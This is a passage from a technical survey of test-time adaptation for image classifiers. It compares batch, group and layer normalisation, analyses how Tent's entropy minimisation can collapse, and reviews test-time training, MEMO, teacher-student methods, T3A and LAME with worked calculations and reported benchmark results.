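
Schneider and colleagues tell users to shuffle the test data so that the statistics average over the classes. This is possible with a stored dataset, but with a live camera at a bus depot, users would have to wait for other vehicles to arrive. Mixing in the source statistics limits the error but also corrects less of any real shift.

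### Batch, group and layer normalisation compared

Group and layer normalisation avoid all three problems because they normalise each image using only its own activations. Layer normalisation averages over all of a layer's channels, while group normalisation divides the channels into groups and averages within each one.

In *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), Niu, Chen and colleagues compared the three types of normalisation, extending an analysis in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023). They used a ResNet-50 with batch normalisation, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, and ViT-Base, a vision transformer with layer normalisation, and adapted each with Tent or with test-time training. In one experiment, they ran Tent on images with Gaussian noise and varied the batch size from 1 to 64. With batch normalisation, accuracy fell steeply for batches smaller than 8. It stayed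 roughly constant for the transformer at noise severities 3 and 5, and for the group-normalised network at severity 3. At severity 5, the group-normalised network did worse with Tent than without adaptation.

Results for all 15 corruptions show how far each network fell or rose at severity 5. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Network | No adaptation | Tent, one image per batch | Tent, images sorted by class |
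|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, batch normalisation | 18.0 | 0.1 | 2.1 |
| ResNet-50, group normalisation | 30.6 | 21.5 | 22.0 |
| ViT-Base, layer normalisation | 29.9 | 47.7 | 47.3 |

With batch normalisation, the network lost nearly all its accuracy under Tent in both settings. With group normalisation, Tent still lowered accuracy on average, but by much less. The transformer gained about 17 points on average, but with one image per batch, its accuracy on shot noise fell from 6.7% to 1.0%.

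Every network had difficulty with a stream that mixed all 15 corruptions. With batch normalisation, Tent did worse on the mixture than on the corruptions one at a time, at both severity 3 and severity 5. The group-normalised network's accuracy fell from 30.6% without adaptation to 13.4% with Tent at severity 5, and from 54.0% to 33.1% at severity 3. The transformer's accuracy fell from 29.9% to 16.5% at severity 5 but rose from 53.8% to 70.2% at severity 3. Normalising each input independently of the rest of the batch was therefore not enough to make Tent safe under severe mixed shifts.

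The outcome also depends on the adaptation method. Test-time training worked with all three networks at the batch sizes tested, up to 8 or 16. It could use batch normalisation even with a single image because it made a batch from 20 altered copies of that image. With the transformer, however, its accuracy varied widely between runs with different image orders.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of the normalisation statistics. Tent also changes γ and β by entropy minimisation, so the near-zero accuracies in the first row may come from bad statistics, bad updates or both. The transformer differs from the other networks in much more than its normalisation, and even the two ResNets start from different accuracies, 18.0% and 30.6%. A cleaner comparison would be to train matching networks in the same way and recompute only the statistics, with no gradient steps.

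Schneider and colleagues came closer to this, since they made no gradient updates at test time. When each corruption arrived separately, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation had a mean corruption error of 72.4%, while the batch-normalised version had 76.7% with source statistics and 62.2% with test statistics. On the shuffled mixture of corruptions, group normalisation did better, with an error of 57.3% compared with 60.9% for batch normalisation with test statistics. Batch statistics are therefore an advantage only when many images share one shift. Niu and colleagues, who generally prefer group normalisation, found a similar exception on balanced streams of severe Gaussian noise, where Tent worked well with batch normalisation but made the group-normalised network worse than its source model.

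Group and layer normalisation are more stable because batch size, mixed shifts and class frequencies cannot alter their statistics. But they correct only changes that the channels of one image share. Suppose a group has two channels with activations of 1 and 3, which normalise to −1 and 1. If fog adds 2 to both, the normalised values do not change. If another corruption adds 4 to the first channel only, the activations become 5 and 3, which normalise to 1 and −1. Batch normalisation could correct this with new statistics for the first channel if enough images shared the corruption.

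Networks with group or layer normalisation have no stored statistics to replace, so Tent can adapt them only by changing γ and β. The gradients for these updates still come from the model's own predictions on the incoming images, so a biased or noisy stream can make the parameters worse even when it doesn't affect the normalisation itself. Under severe shifts, these updates can make a group-normalised network collapse.

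## Entropy minimisation and how it collapses

Many later TTA methods have kept Tent's objective, entropy minimisation. It can make an uncertain correct prediction more confident, but after enough steps it can also cause a network to give every image the same label.

### The Tent algorithm

Tent works on any trained network that outputs class probabilities and has gradients. In a network with batch normalisation, Wang and colleagues first discard the stored source means and variances. The trainable parameters are the scale γ and shift β of every channel in every normalisation layer, which together make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Everything else stays frozen, including the convolution weights and the classifier head. For each batch of B images, the algorithm then goes through these steps:

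1. Run the batch through the network, using the batch's own mean and variance in each batch normalisation layer.
2. Output the predicted labels.
3. Compute the average entropy of the predictions, L = (1/B) Σ H.
4. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every γ and β.
5. Take one step, γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ and β ← β − η ∂L/∂β, where η is the learning rate, and keep the new values for the next batch.

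On ImageNet-C, Wang and colleagues used batches of 64 images, a learning rate of 0.00025 and momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous steps to each new one.

The choice of a small set of trainable parameters affects performance. When Wang and colleagues updated only the last layer, the error could fall at first but rose with further steps. When they updated every parameter, the network never did better than the source model.

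In 2020, Tent achieved the lowest error yet reported on ImageNet-C, 44.0%. The best competing methods changed the training instead, with adversarial noise giving an error of 50.2% and the addition of stylised images lowering it to 47.4%. On CIFAR-100-C at severity 5, the source model's error was 67.2%. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics reduced this to 42.6%, and Tent reduced it to 37.3%. Tent also helped a network trained on computer-rendered objects recognise real ones, reducing its error from 56.1% to 45.6%. On this larger shift, updating every layer except the head reduced the error further, to 39.6%. Several later methods outperform Tent on these corruption benchmarks.

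### What one step does to a prediction

The gradient of the entropy with respect to a logit shows what Tent rewards. Raising the logit z(c) changes every probability, because the probabilities have to sum to one:

∂p(k)/∂z(c) = p(k) (1[k = c] − p(c))

Here 1[k = c] equals 1 when k and c are the same class and 0 otherwise. Differentiating H = −Σ p(k) log p(k) gives

∂H/∂z(c) = −Σₖ (log p(k) + 1) · ∂p(k)/∂z(c)

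= −p(c) (log p(c) + 1) + p(c) Σₖ p(k) (log p(k) + 1)

= −p(c) (log p(c) + H)

The last line follows because Σ p(k) log p(k) is −H and the probabilities sum to one.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so it raises a logit when log p(c) + H is positive, that is, when p(c) exceeds e^(−H). For the foggy car from the first section, with probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, e^(−H) is 0.435. A step raises the logit for "car" by 0.283η and lowers those for "bus" and "lorry" by about 0.14η each.

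With two classes the arithmetic is simpler. If p = (0.7, 0.3), the entropy is 0.611, and the two gradients are

−0.7 × (−0.357 + 0.611) = −0.178

−0.3 × (−1.204 + 0.611) = +0.178

A step therefore raises the larger logit and lowers the smaller one by the same amount. If the logits could move freely and η = 1, one step would raise the larger probability from 0.70 to 0.77. This is an improvement if the first class is correct, but if the second is correct, the probability of the correct class falls from 0.30 to 0.23.

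For two classes, the magnitude of the entropy gradient with respect to each logit simplifies to p(1 − p) log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the larger predicted probability.

| Larger probability | Push from entropy |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.097 |
| 0.70 | 0.178 |
| 0.82 | 0.224 |
| 0.90 | 0.198 |
| 0.99 | 0.045 |
| 0.999 | 0.007 |

The push is zero when the two classes are equally likely, peaks near p = 0.82, and vanishes as the prediction approaches certainty. If the network gives 0.99 to the wrong class, the standard supervised loss raises the correct logit by 0.99η, whereas entropy minimisation lowers it by 0.045η. Entropy minimisation alone never reverses a prediction, so any correction has to come from other images.

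### Why the steps often help

Images affect each other's logits because Tent changes logits by updating γ and β, which apply to every image. A step that raises the "car" logit for one foggy car therefore tends to raise it for other images with similar features.

Suppose the network gives "car" a probability of 0.9 for one foggy car, but mistakes a similar car for a bus, giving "bus" a probability of 0.55. The first image pushes towards "car" by 0.198, and the second pushes towards "bus" by only 0.050. If changes to the shared parameters affect both predictions in the same way, the net step is towards "car", and enough such steps correct the mistake. This works when the more confident of two similar predictions is usually correct, the pattern Wang and colleagues found on corrupted images.

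That pattern is only part of the explanation. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested how Tent adapts without the images that the network already gets right. They took ImageNet-C photographs with Gaussian noise at severity 3, set some aside for testing, and used the true labels to filter the rest. In one version they removed every image that the network initially classified correctly, and in others every image whose correct class was among its top 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 50 guesses. Tent then adapted for 1,000 steps on the remaining images.

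With no images removed, accuracy on the test images rose by 12.38 points. It still rose by 10.50 points without the initially correct images, which were 45% of the set, and by 7.88 points without any image whose correct class was among the model's top ten guesses. The model's predictions were also more confident on the removed images. The initially correct images had an average entropy of 1.85, compared with 2.84 for the whole set, so the remaining images must have averaged about 3.65.

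Updates from wrong predictions can therefore improve predictions on other images. One possible reason is that, whatever label the network predicts, much of each update compensates for the noise, which affects all the images. The test covers one moderate corruption and a short run, so it doesn't show that wrong predictions are harmless under severe noise or over a long stream.

### The same answer for every image

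A collapsed network can nearly minimise Tent's loss, because the loss does not depend on whether the most probable class varies between images. Wang and colleagues recognised the problem for a single image, where the network can reach zero entropy by assigning all probability to the top class. They argued that optimising shared parameters over a whole batch prevents this. Sharing parameters does stop the method from fitting each image separately, but predicting the same class for every image with full confidence also minimises the batch average.

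Tent can also end up giving every image the same prediction with the head frozen. If the scale γ is 0 in some channel of a normalisation layer, that channel's output equals the shift β for every image. Residual connections carry activations around the layer, so a ResNet has to change in many places before its output is constant. But a change in β shifts the features of every image at once, and it can move them all towards the region that the head assigns to one class.

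A small calculation shows how this can begin. Let the only trainable parameter be a number b, added to the "bus" logit of every image. In each batch, the network labels 60% of the images "bus" and 40% "car", always with a probability of 0.7. Each bus prediction pushes b up by 0.178 and each car prediction pushes it down by the same amount, so the average push is 0.6 × 0.178 − 0.4 × 0.178 = 0.036 upwards. The table shows b as it grows.

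| b | Probability of "bus" where the first label was "bus" | Probability of "car" where the first label was "car" | Average push on b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.036 |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 1.8 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.997 | 0.015 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.9999 | 0.0008 | 0.003 |

As b rises, the bus predictions approach the confidence at which they push b upwards most strongly. The car predictions weaken towards even odds, where their downward push on b falls to zero, and once past even odds they push b upwards too. The network eventually labels everything "bus", even if all its labels were correct at the start.

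If the same 60 and 40 per cent of predictions start with a higher confidence of 0.95, b instead settles at about 0.36, and the network still gives "car" a probability of 0.93 on the images it first labelled that way. At this level of confidence, any weakening of the car predictions increases their push, which limits further change. When the two labels are equally common, a slight lead for either class grows if all predictions are less confident than the peak near 0.82, and shrinks if they are all more confident.

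A real network has thousands of γ and β values, which can separate the classes as well as shift them together, so 0.82 is not a practical threshold. The calculation shows only that collapse doesn't require a faulty image or a bug in the method. When confidence is low, it is enough for the network to predict one label slightly more often than the others. Nielen and colleagues argue that distribution shift often causes this imbalance before adaptation starts, a claim examined in a later section.

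### Inflating the logits

Entropy also falls if the network scales up all its logits by the same factor. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *ZeroSiam*, call this a shortcut, meaning a way to lower the loss that does not help the model classify new data. In the example with p = (0.7, 0.3), multiplying both logits by 2 raises the larger probability to 0.84 and reduces the entropy from 0.61 to 0.43. Multiplying them by 10 raises the probability to 0.9998 and reduces the entropy to 0.002. The predicted label is the same each time, so accuracy does not change.

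A side effect of inflation is that the model's confidence no longer matches its chance of being right. Inflation also shrinks the gradients of both correct and incorrect predictions towards zero, which makes existing mistakes harder to correct.

Researchers disagree about how much logit growth matters in TTA. Logits can grow even when the final layer is frozen, because they are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If changes to γ and β double the features, the logits roughly double too. Press and colleagues mention earlier work in which logit growth made entropy minimisation fail on a toy dataset, but they say that this does not happen in most TTA settings because the final layer stays frozen.

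Chen and colleagues observed this kind of growth when they ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation, using snowy ImageNet-C images at severity 5. The length of the logit vector grew rapidly while accuracy collapsed. They also measured centre dominance, which is the length of the average logit vector divided by the length of the individual vectors. It is 0 for two images with logits of (1, −1) and (−1, 1), because their average is zero, and 1 if both images have logits of (1, −1). Centre dominance increased over time under Tent, so the images' logits increasingly pointed the same way.

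Uniform growth of the logits leaves every label unchanged, so it cannot have caused the fall in accuracy by itself. The convergence on one direction is a more direct explanation. But both happened in the same run, and the traces do not show whether the growth sped up the convergence. The remedy that Chen and colleagues propose acts on both, so it does not separate their effects either.

### One collapse, followed in time

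In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 with group normalisation. They used shuffled ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise, at severity 3 in one run and severity 5 in the other. At each step they recorded the predicted classes and the gradient norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared gradients of the trainable parameters.

At severity 3, adaptation worked and the gradient norm stayed within a stable range. At severity 5, accuracy improved at first. Then the norm climbed, predictions began to concentrate on one class, and the norm fell to almost zero as the network came to predict that class for every image. Feature redundancy, discussed in a later section, rose sharply during the collapse. In separate runs on one image at a time, Tent's accuracy on this noise at severity 5 was 2.5%, versus 18.0% for the source model.

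The gradient norm finally drops because nearly all predictions are close to certain, where the gradient of the entropy approaches zero. This can look like successful convergence, since a model that has settled on a good solution also has small gradients. Recovery is then unlikely, because even if the noise cleared, a network that still gave one class a probability close to 1 would receive almost no gradient to move it away.

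Niu and colleagues interpret the rise in the norm as a sign that some noisy images produce large gradients, which disrupt the adaptation. The trace fits this explanation, but it also fits others. In the calculation with buses and cars, the average push rises almost fivefold and then drops to nearly zero, although no image is unusual. The norm may therefore rise because collapse has already begun. Experiments that remove the suspect images provide stronger evidence and are covered with the methods for preventing collapse.

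The size of an image's gradient also depends on more than its entropy. The gradient for γ or β is the entropy's gradient with respect to the logits, multiplied by how strongly the logits respond to that parameter, which differs between images. Niu and colleagues found some low-entropy images with large gradients and some high-entropy ones with small gradients. They add that the typical gradient norm varies between models and types of shift, so an operator could not choose one alarm level for all of them.

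The number of initial mistakes does not determine the outcome either. The table shows accuracy in per cent for the same kind of network at severity 5, on streams sorted by class.

| Corruption | Source model | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 17.9 | 2.6 |
| Fog | 33.6 | 1.8 |
| Frost | 47.4 | 21.9 |
| Pixelation | 28.4 | 49.4 |
| Brightness | 69.2 | 70.5 |

On frost, the source model was right almost half the time, and Tent cut its accuracy by more than half. On pixelation, the source model made far more mistakes, yet Tent raised accuracy by 21 points. Tent lowered accuracy on 11 of the 15 corruptions and raised it on the other four. How the mistakes are distributed across classes may matter more than how many there are, as in the calculation with buses and cars.

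### Clusters that tighten and then drift

Press and colleagues studied the network's embeddings, the feature vectors it computes for each image, to explain both the early gains and the later failure. They propose that entropy minimisation has two phases. In the first, the embeddings form tighter clusters that stay close to where the network placed each class in training, and accuracy rises. In the second, the clusters remain tight but move away from those positions, and accuracy falls.

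To test this, Press and colleagues ran Tent on a ResNet-50 for 50,000 steps on three collections of corrupted ImageNet photographs. Many ImageNet classes closely resemble one another, so they used 16 broader classes for the analysis, which cover about 20% of the images. They divided the embeddings into 16 clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that does not use labels. They then took two measurements.

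The Silhouette score measures how well separated the clusters are. If a is an image's average distance to the other members of its cluster and b its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, its score is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

An image with a = 1 and b = 4 has a score of 0.75, and one equally close to both clusters has a score of 0. The score for a dataset is the average over its images.

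The Shift distance measures how far the clusters are from the original class positions. Press and colleagues computed the average embedding of each class on clean ImageNet validation images, then paired each average with one cluster centre in the way that minimised the total distance. The Shift distance is the average distance within these pairs.

They split each run at the step with the highest accuracy. The Silhouette score rose in more than 98% of cases, both before and after this peak. Before the peak, datasets with larger rises in the score had larger gains in accuracy (correlation 0.70), while the Shift distance barely changed and sometimes fell. After the peak, the Shift distance grew markedly, and larger growth went with larger losses of accuracy (correlation −0.79).

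Cluster tightness alone is a poor indicator of whether adaptation is working, since clusters keep tightening while the model fails. The Silhouette score does not show which class a cluster belongs to, and a cluster of cars and buses can be as compact as one of buses alone.

Press and colleagues explain the pattern by comparing entropy minimisation with expectation-maximisation, a classical clustering algorithm that alternates between assigning points to clusters and adjusting the clusters to fit their points. In Tent, the network's predictions correspond to the assignments and the gradient step corresponds to the adjustment. Because the network is already trained, the first clusters mostly match the true classes. Unlike ordinary clustering, which leaves the points where they are, Tent moves the embeddings, and nothing in its objective ties them to their original positions. In a simulation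 with artificial points, well-placed starting centres led to the correct clusters, while displaced ones led to clusters that mixed several classes.

The comparison is more an analogy than a proof, because one gradient step on γ and β does not carry out the full adjustment of the classical algorithm. The two correlations are also limited evidence, because splitting the run at peak accuracy guarantees that accuracy falls in the second phase, and anything that grows steadily with the number of steps would grow there too. The differences between datasets make the link with drift more convincing, but they do not establish that drift causes the loss of accuracy. Testing that would require an experiment that holds the embeddings near their original positions, changes nothing else, and checks whether accuracy still falls.

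The method EATA, which penalises changes to the model's weights, provides indirect evidence. According to Press and colleagues, it was the only method in the earlier *RDumb* study whose accuracy did not degrade on long streams. But EATA also filters the images it learns from, and in Hwang and colleagues' comparison it too lost accuracy when adaptation continued across corruptions.

### Later evidence on the two phases

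*COME* (2024) also reports that Tent briefly improves on the initial model before accuracy drops quickly and the model collapses. It concludes that entropy minimisation is inherently unsuited to TTA. Han, Na and Hwang (2025), in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, found that continual adaptation with this objective often ends with the model predicting a single class for all images. Together with the severity 5 run on Gaussian noise, these results support the sequence of early success and later failure. They concern accuracy and predicted classes, so they do not test whether drifting clusters cause the failure.

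The second phase does not always occur. Press and colleagues describe CIFAR-10 as an outlier because Tent's accuracy on it had not degraded even after 100 million images. In their own runs on CIFAR-10-C, adaptation changed the predicted label of only zero to five images per dataset on average. If the predictions were already confident and well separated, entropy minimisation would have had little effect from the start. That would explain the stability, but they did not test it.

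In an earlier experiment, Wang and colleagues compared a network's features before and after adaptation on CIFAR-100-C images with Gaussian noise. Re-estimating the normalisation statistics brought the features closer to those of clean images, but Tent moved them further away, and they came to resemble the features of a network adapted using the true labels. Adaptation can therefore succeed without returning features to their clean values, which suggests that some kinds of movement away from those values are useful and that distance alone cannot identify harmful drift. This need not contradict the finding by Press and colleagues that the distance mostly stayed the same during the successful phase, because they compared the centres of clusters instead of the features of individual images.

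Nielen and colleagues revise the start of this account. They argue that clusters of different classes can merge before the first update, because the shift moves features while the head's decision boundaries stay fixed. Similar images receive similar gradients, so the updates tighten the merged group instead of separating it. In one of their examples, a network trained on tissue images from one hospital placed more than half of another hospital's tumour images on the "normal" side of the boundary, and adaptation pulled the tumour and normal images on that side together.

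Their pictures of merging clusters are two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, so they illustrate the idea better than they test it. Both accounts may be right about different cases. Press and colleagues' simulation already included a bad starting point, and initial merging alone does not easily explain a model that gains accuracy for thousands of steps before failing. If the harmful merging is present at the start, an operator might detect it by measuring the source model, but if the damage comes from later drift, the source model may look normal, and only monitoring or limiting the number of updates would help.

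## Adapting with other signals

Tent uses the network's confidence in its predictions as its signal. Other methods use a second task, the agreement between altered copies of an image, or a second copy of the network. Still others leave the features unchanged and adapt only the classifier or its outputs. These choices affect how errors build up and whether the network can end up giving every image the same label.

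### Training on a second task

In test-time training, a network has a shared encoder with parameters θₑ and two heads, one for the main task (θₘ) and one for an auxiliary task (θₛ). Sun and colleagues train all three parts together by minimising the sum of two losses over n labelled images:

(1/n) Σ [ℓₘ(xᵢ, yᵢ; θₑ, θₘ) + ℓₛ(xᵢ; θₑ, θₛ)]

The auxiliary loss ℓₛ, here for the rotation task, does not use the label yᵢ. At test time, the method takes one unlabelled image or a batch of them, updates θₑ to lower ℓₛ, and then uses the main head to predict from the updated features.

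For a small learning rate η, one auxiliary step changes the main loss by approximately

Δℓₘ ≈ −η ∇ℓₘ · ∇ℓₛ

Both gradients are with respect to the shared parameters. If their dot product is negative, the auxiliary step makes the main task worse.

Sun and colleagues work through a case with a linear encoder A, in which the main head predicts v · Ax and the auxiliary head predicts w · Ax. If eₘ and eₛ are the amounts by which the two predictions fall short of their targets, the dot product of the gradients is

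eₘ eₛ (v · w) ‖x‖²

Suppose x and w have length 1, v · w is 0.5, and both predictions are too low by 1. With η = 0.4, an auxiliary step raises the main prediction by 0.2 and reduces its error to 0.8. If a shift instead makes the auxiliary prediction too high by 1 while the main prediction is still too low by 1, the step lowers the main prediction by 0.2 and increases its error to 1.2. The auxiliary error shrinks to 0.6 in both cases, so the harm cannot be detected from the auxiliary loss. Errors with opposite signs can first appear on shifted data, so successful joint training does not rule them out.

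For smooth, convex losses, Sun and colleagues proved that a small enough step lowers the main loss whenever the dot product is sufficiently positive. Neural network losses are not convex, so they also measured the relationship on the 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. The average dot product had a correlation of 0.93 with the improvement from standard test-time training and 0.89 with that from the online version. *Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (2026) similarly reports that when language models train on text they have generated, conflict between the gradients for generated and real text predicts how much an update harms the prediction of real text. But computing the main gradient requires labels, or real text for a language model, so an operator could not use this measure to decide whether to adapt.

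The auxiliary task also has to suit the images. On video frames, Sun and colleagues found that rotation training raised accuracy on ships from 66.7% to 77.8% but left accuracy on aeroplanes at 70.2%. Many aeroplane frames had black margins that revealed the rotation, and others showed the plane in open sky, where even people often could not tell which way was up. In *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022) found that rotation training lowered accuracy on classes usually photographed from above, which look plausible in any orientation.

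"Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders" hides 75% of an image's patches and trains the network for 20 steps to reconstruct them, then restores the original weights before the next image. On ImageNet-C at severity 5, this raised average accuracy from 32.1% to 43.3%, with a gain on every corruption. Before testing, the encoder was trained only to reconstruct images, then frozen while the classification head learned to use its features. Training the encoder for recognition worked poorly, because test-time reconstruction then removed features that the head relied on.

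Even a suitable task can cause harm if the encoder overfits to it. Liu, Kothari and colleagues, in *TTT++* (2021), calculate the accuracy in the extreme case where the features retain nothing about the main label m beyond what the auxiliary label s reveals:

accuracy = Σₛ P(s) Σₘ P(m | s)²

With two classes and an auxiliary label that matches the class 90% of the time, this gives 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and with a 60% match it gives 52%. A randomly chosen rotation is unrelated to the class, so with ten equally common classes the accuracy would be 10%, the same as guessing. The calculation assumes that the features keep their original overall distribution. To encourage this, TTT++ stores the mean and covariance of the training features and penalises departures from them. It also replaces rotation with a contrastive task, which pulls the features of two altered copies of an image together and pushes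 the features of different images apart.

These changes do not remove the risk of harm. *CTA* (Barbeau, Fekri and colleagues, 2025) reports that TTT++ averaged 81.5% on CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, compared with 66.0% for an ordinary supervised network. Yet TTT++ did worse than that network on defocus blur, zoom blur, brightness and elastic distortion, the four corruptions on which the network was most accurate. On defocus blur, TTT++ reached 86.0% and the supervised network 90.9%. Some of the loss may come from joint training, which the supervised network did not have. The paper's own method, CTA, trains a separate contrastive encoder and aligns its features with those of the supervised one. Alignment alone gave 70% to 72%. With test-time updates, CTA averaged 87.4% and did better than the supervised network on all 15 corruptions.

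Joint training can also fail to prepare a network for test-time updates. When *MT3* (2021) jointly trained a network with a loss that only pulls copies of the same image together, one test-time step lowered accuracy by 0.5% on average, and ten steps lowered it further. *MT3* therefore includes the test-time step in training. *T3R* (2026), which adapts networks for graph data, rotates the gradients of the two tasks into closer alignment.

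### Agreement across altered copies

MEMO, which Zhang, Levine and Finn introduced in 2022, needs no special training. It makes copies of a single image with different crops or colours and averages the network's predictions for them. It then updates the network's weights to lower the entropy of this average, labels the original image, and restores the source model's weights.

The entropy of the average has two parts:

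H(p̄) = average of H(p_b) + average of KL(p_b ‖ p̄)

Here p_b is the prediction for copy b, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Suppose the network gives one copy a 0.9 probability of "car" and another a 0.9 probability of "bus". Each prediction has an entropy of 0.33, so Tent would treat both as already fairly confident. Their average is 50:50 and has an entropy of 0.69, of which 0.37 comes from the disagreement. MEMO therefore pushes the predictions towards agreement as well as confidence.

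MEMO can reinforce a wrong answer. Every altered copy of a foggy bus still contains fog, and if the network labels them all "car", the update makes it more confident in that label. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) reports that MEMO raised accuracy from 18.0% to 25.0% on ImageNet-C at severity 5, and from 36.2% to 40.9% on ImageNet-R. On DomainNet-126, where a network trained on photographs has to recognise other styles of image, it lowered accuracy from 54.7% to 53.2%. MEMO also took 508 seconds to process 10,000 CIFAR-10-C images, compared with 3.4 seconds for the source model.

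Test-time prompt tuning applies the same principle to CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing its features with those of a text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a bus". The method replaces the prompt's ordinary words with adjustable vectors and tunes them to make the predictions for the altered copies of the image agree, using only the copies with confident predictions. It then outputs the class whose updated prompt best matches the image. Because the image encoder stays frozen, prompt tuning can move the boundaries between classes but cannot recover details that the encoder failed to extract from a foggy image.

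### A teacher that follows its student

Teacher–student methods keep two copies of the network, which start with the same weights. The student learns by gradient steps to match the teacher's predictions, while the teacher slowly follows the student:

θ_T(n) = β θ_T(n − 1) + (1 − β) θ_S(n)

Here θ_T(n) and θ_S(n) are the weights of the teacher and the student after batch n, and β is usually 0.999. CoTTA, which Qin Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, averages the teacher's predictions over several altered copies of an image when the source model's confidence is low. It also resets a few randomly chosen student weights to their source values at every step. The final label usually comes from the teacher, whose averaged weights fluctuate less than the student's.

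Averaging slows the spread of errors but does not correct them. If the teacher mistakes foggy buses for cars, its predictions serve as training targets, known as pseudo-labels, and the student learns the mistake. The teacher's weights then move towards the student's, so its next pseudo-labels may be slightly worse. Expanding the formula gives

θ_T(n) = βⁿ θ(0) + (1 − β) Σᵢ βⁿ⁻ⁱ θ_S(i)

The direct weight on the source model, θ(0), is 37% after 1,000 batches and 0.7% after 5,000. With β = 0.9999, the same decline takes ten times as long. Once this weight is lost, the teacher no longer restrains a student that has drifted in a bad direction. The loss does no harm by itself, because the student also started from the source model.

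Short tests can miss this. Sójka and colleagues used a ResNet-50 and trained the student only to match the teacher, without CoTTA's resets. After one pass through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C, the student's average accuracy was 27.3%, above the source model's 18.0%. Over 20 passes it averaged 7.9%, and on 7.5 million images from the CCC benchmark it averaged 1.6%.

To remedy this, they set β to 1, which freezes the teacher at its source weights, and take the final predictions from the student. Batch normalisation still adapts in both copies. The frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but the student's errors cannot make the teacher's pseudo-labels worse. With this change, the student averaged 28.8% on one pass, 31.3% over 20 passes and 27.2% on CCC.

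Sójka and colleagues then froze the teacher in four complete methods. AdaContrast adds a contrastive loss, RoTTA trains on a class-balanced memory of recent images, and PETAL extends CoTTA with a penalty based on the source weights. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five long streams: CCC, and 20 repetitions each of CIFAR-10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126.

| Method | Moving teacher, batches of 10 | Frozen teacher, batches of 10 | Moving teacher, batches of 64 | Frozen teacher, batches of 64 |
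|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaContrast | 26.0 | 48.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 |
| CoTTA | 16.9 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 45.1 |
| RoTTA | 39.3 | 46.7 | 38.1 | 46.1 |
| PETAL | 31.5 | 40.8 | 41.1 | 44.5 |

The source model averaged 36.4%. Accuracy fell at least one point below the source model in 21 of the 40 combinations of method, stream and batch size with a moving teacher, and in three with a frozen one. Sójka and colleagues use "collapse" for any result below the source model, which this report calls harm, whether or not the network predicted a single class. They also tracked the images that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model did not. The share of these images rose over time in most experiments with a moving teacher but stayed stable with a frozen one. Features also became much less diverse in several of the failing runs, which is discussed in the next section.

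Freezing the teacher can reduce accuracy. CoTTA with a moving teacher reached 52.8% accuracy on repeated ImageNet-C with batches of 64, the best result of any method in that setting, and freezing the teacher reduced this to 35.4%. On a single pass through CIFAR-10-C, freezing it reduced accuracy from 82.2% to 68.6%. Freezing the teacher only after the first pass recovered some of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-C but lowered accuracy on DomainNet-126.

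A simpler baseline, which only re-estimates the batch normalisation statistics, averaged 46.4% with batches of 64. This was higher than three of the four frozen-teacher methods, so only AdaContrast clearly gained from its updates in that setting. The benefit of freezing the teacher also depends on the learning rate. When Sójka and colleagues used test labels to choose the best rate for each dataset, CoTTA averaged 59.5% over the four repeated streams with a moving teacher and 53.1% with a frozen one. A frozen teacher therefore seems most useful as protection against unsuitable settings.

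### Changing only the classifier or its outputs

T3A (Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2021) replaces the classifier head and leaves the encoder frozen. An ordinary head has one weight vector per class and scores each class by how well its vector matches the image's features. T3A adds each incoming image's features to a collection for the predicted class, keeps the most confident examples, and uses their average as the new class vector. It then labels the image with the class whose vector matches best.

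Suppose the original vectors are (1, 0) for "car" and (0, 1) for "bus", and fog moves a car's features to (0.64, 0.77). The scores are 0.64 for "car" and 0.77 for "bus", so T3A adds the car to the bus collection. The bus vector becomes (0.32, 0.88), and the next identical car scores 0.88 for "bus". The wrong class's lead has grown from 0.13 to 0.24. When most predictions are right, the same process moves the class vectors to better positions, but the benefit may stop growing early. According to *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, T3A stopped improving after about 2,000 images on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C.

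LAME changes no parameters at all. *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, the paper that introduced it, adjusts the output probabilities so that images with similar features receive similar labels. If q_i(c) is the original probability of class c for image i, and w_ij measures the similarity of images i and j, LAME repeats the update

z_i(c) ∝ q_i(c) exp(Σⱼ w_ij z_j(c))

until the adjusted probabilities z settle. Take an image with probabilities of 0.45 for "car" and 0.55 for "bus". If it has two neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5 and a 0.9 probability of "car", the first update raises its own probability of "car" to 0.65. This works well when a batch contains many images of the same class. If the nearest neighbours belong to other classes, the update can overturn a correct prediction.

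Neither method changes the features, so restoring the original head or outputs undoes any harm, but features degraded by the shift stay degraded. If fog gives a car and a bus the same features, no classifier that uses only those features can separate them.

### Correcting the features of multimodal models

Features can also change without any update to the weights. *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs* (Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that accept images. These models convert an image into a sequence of visual tokens, which are vectors that represent different parts of the image, and the language model processes the whole sequence. An ordinary classifier uses one vector per image.

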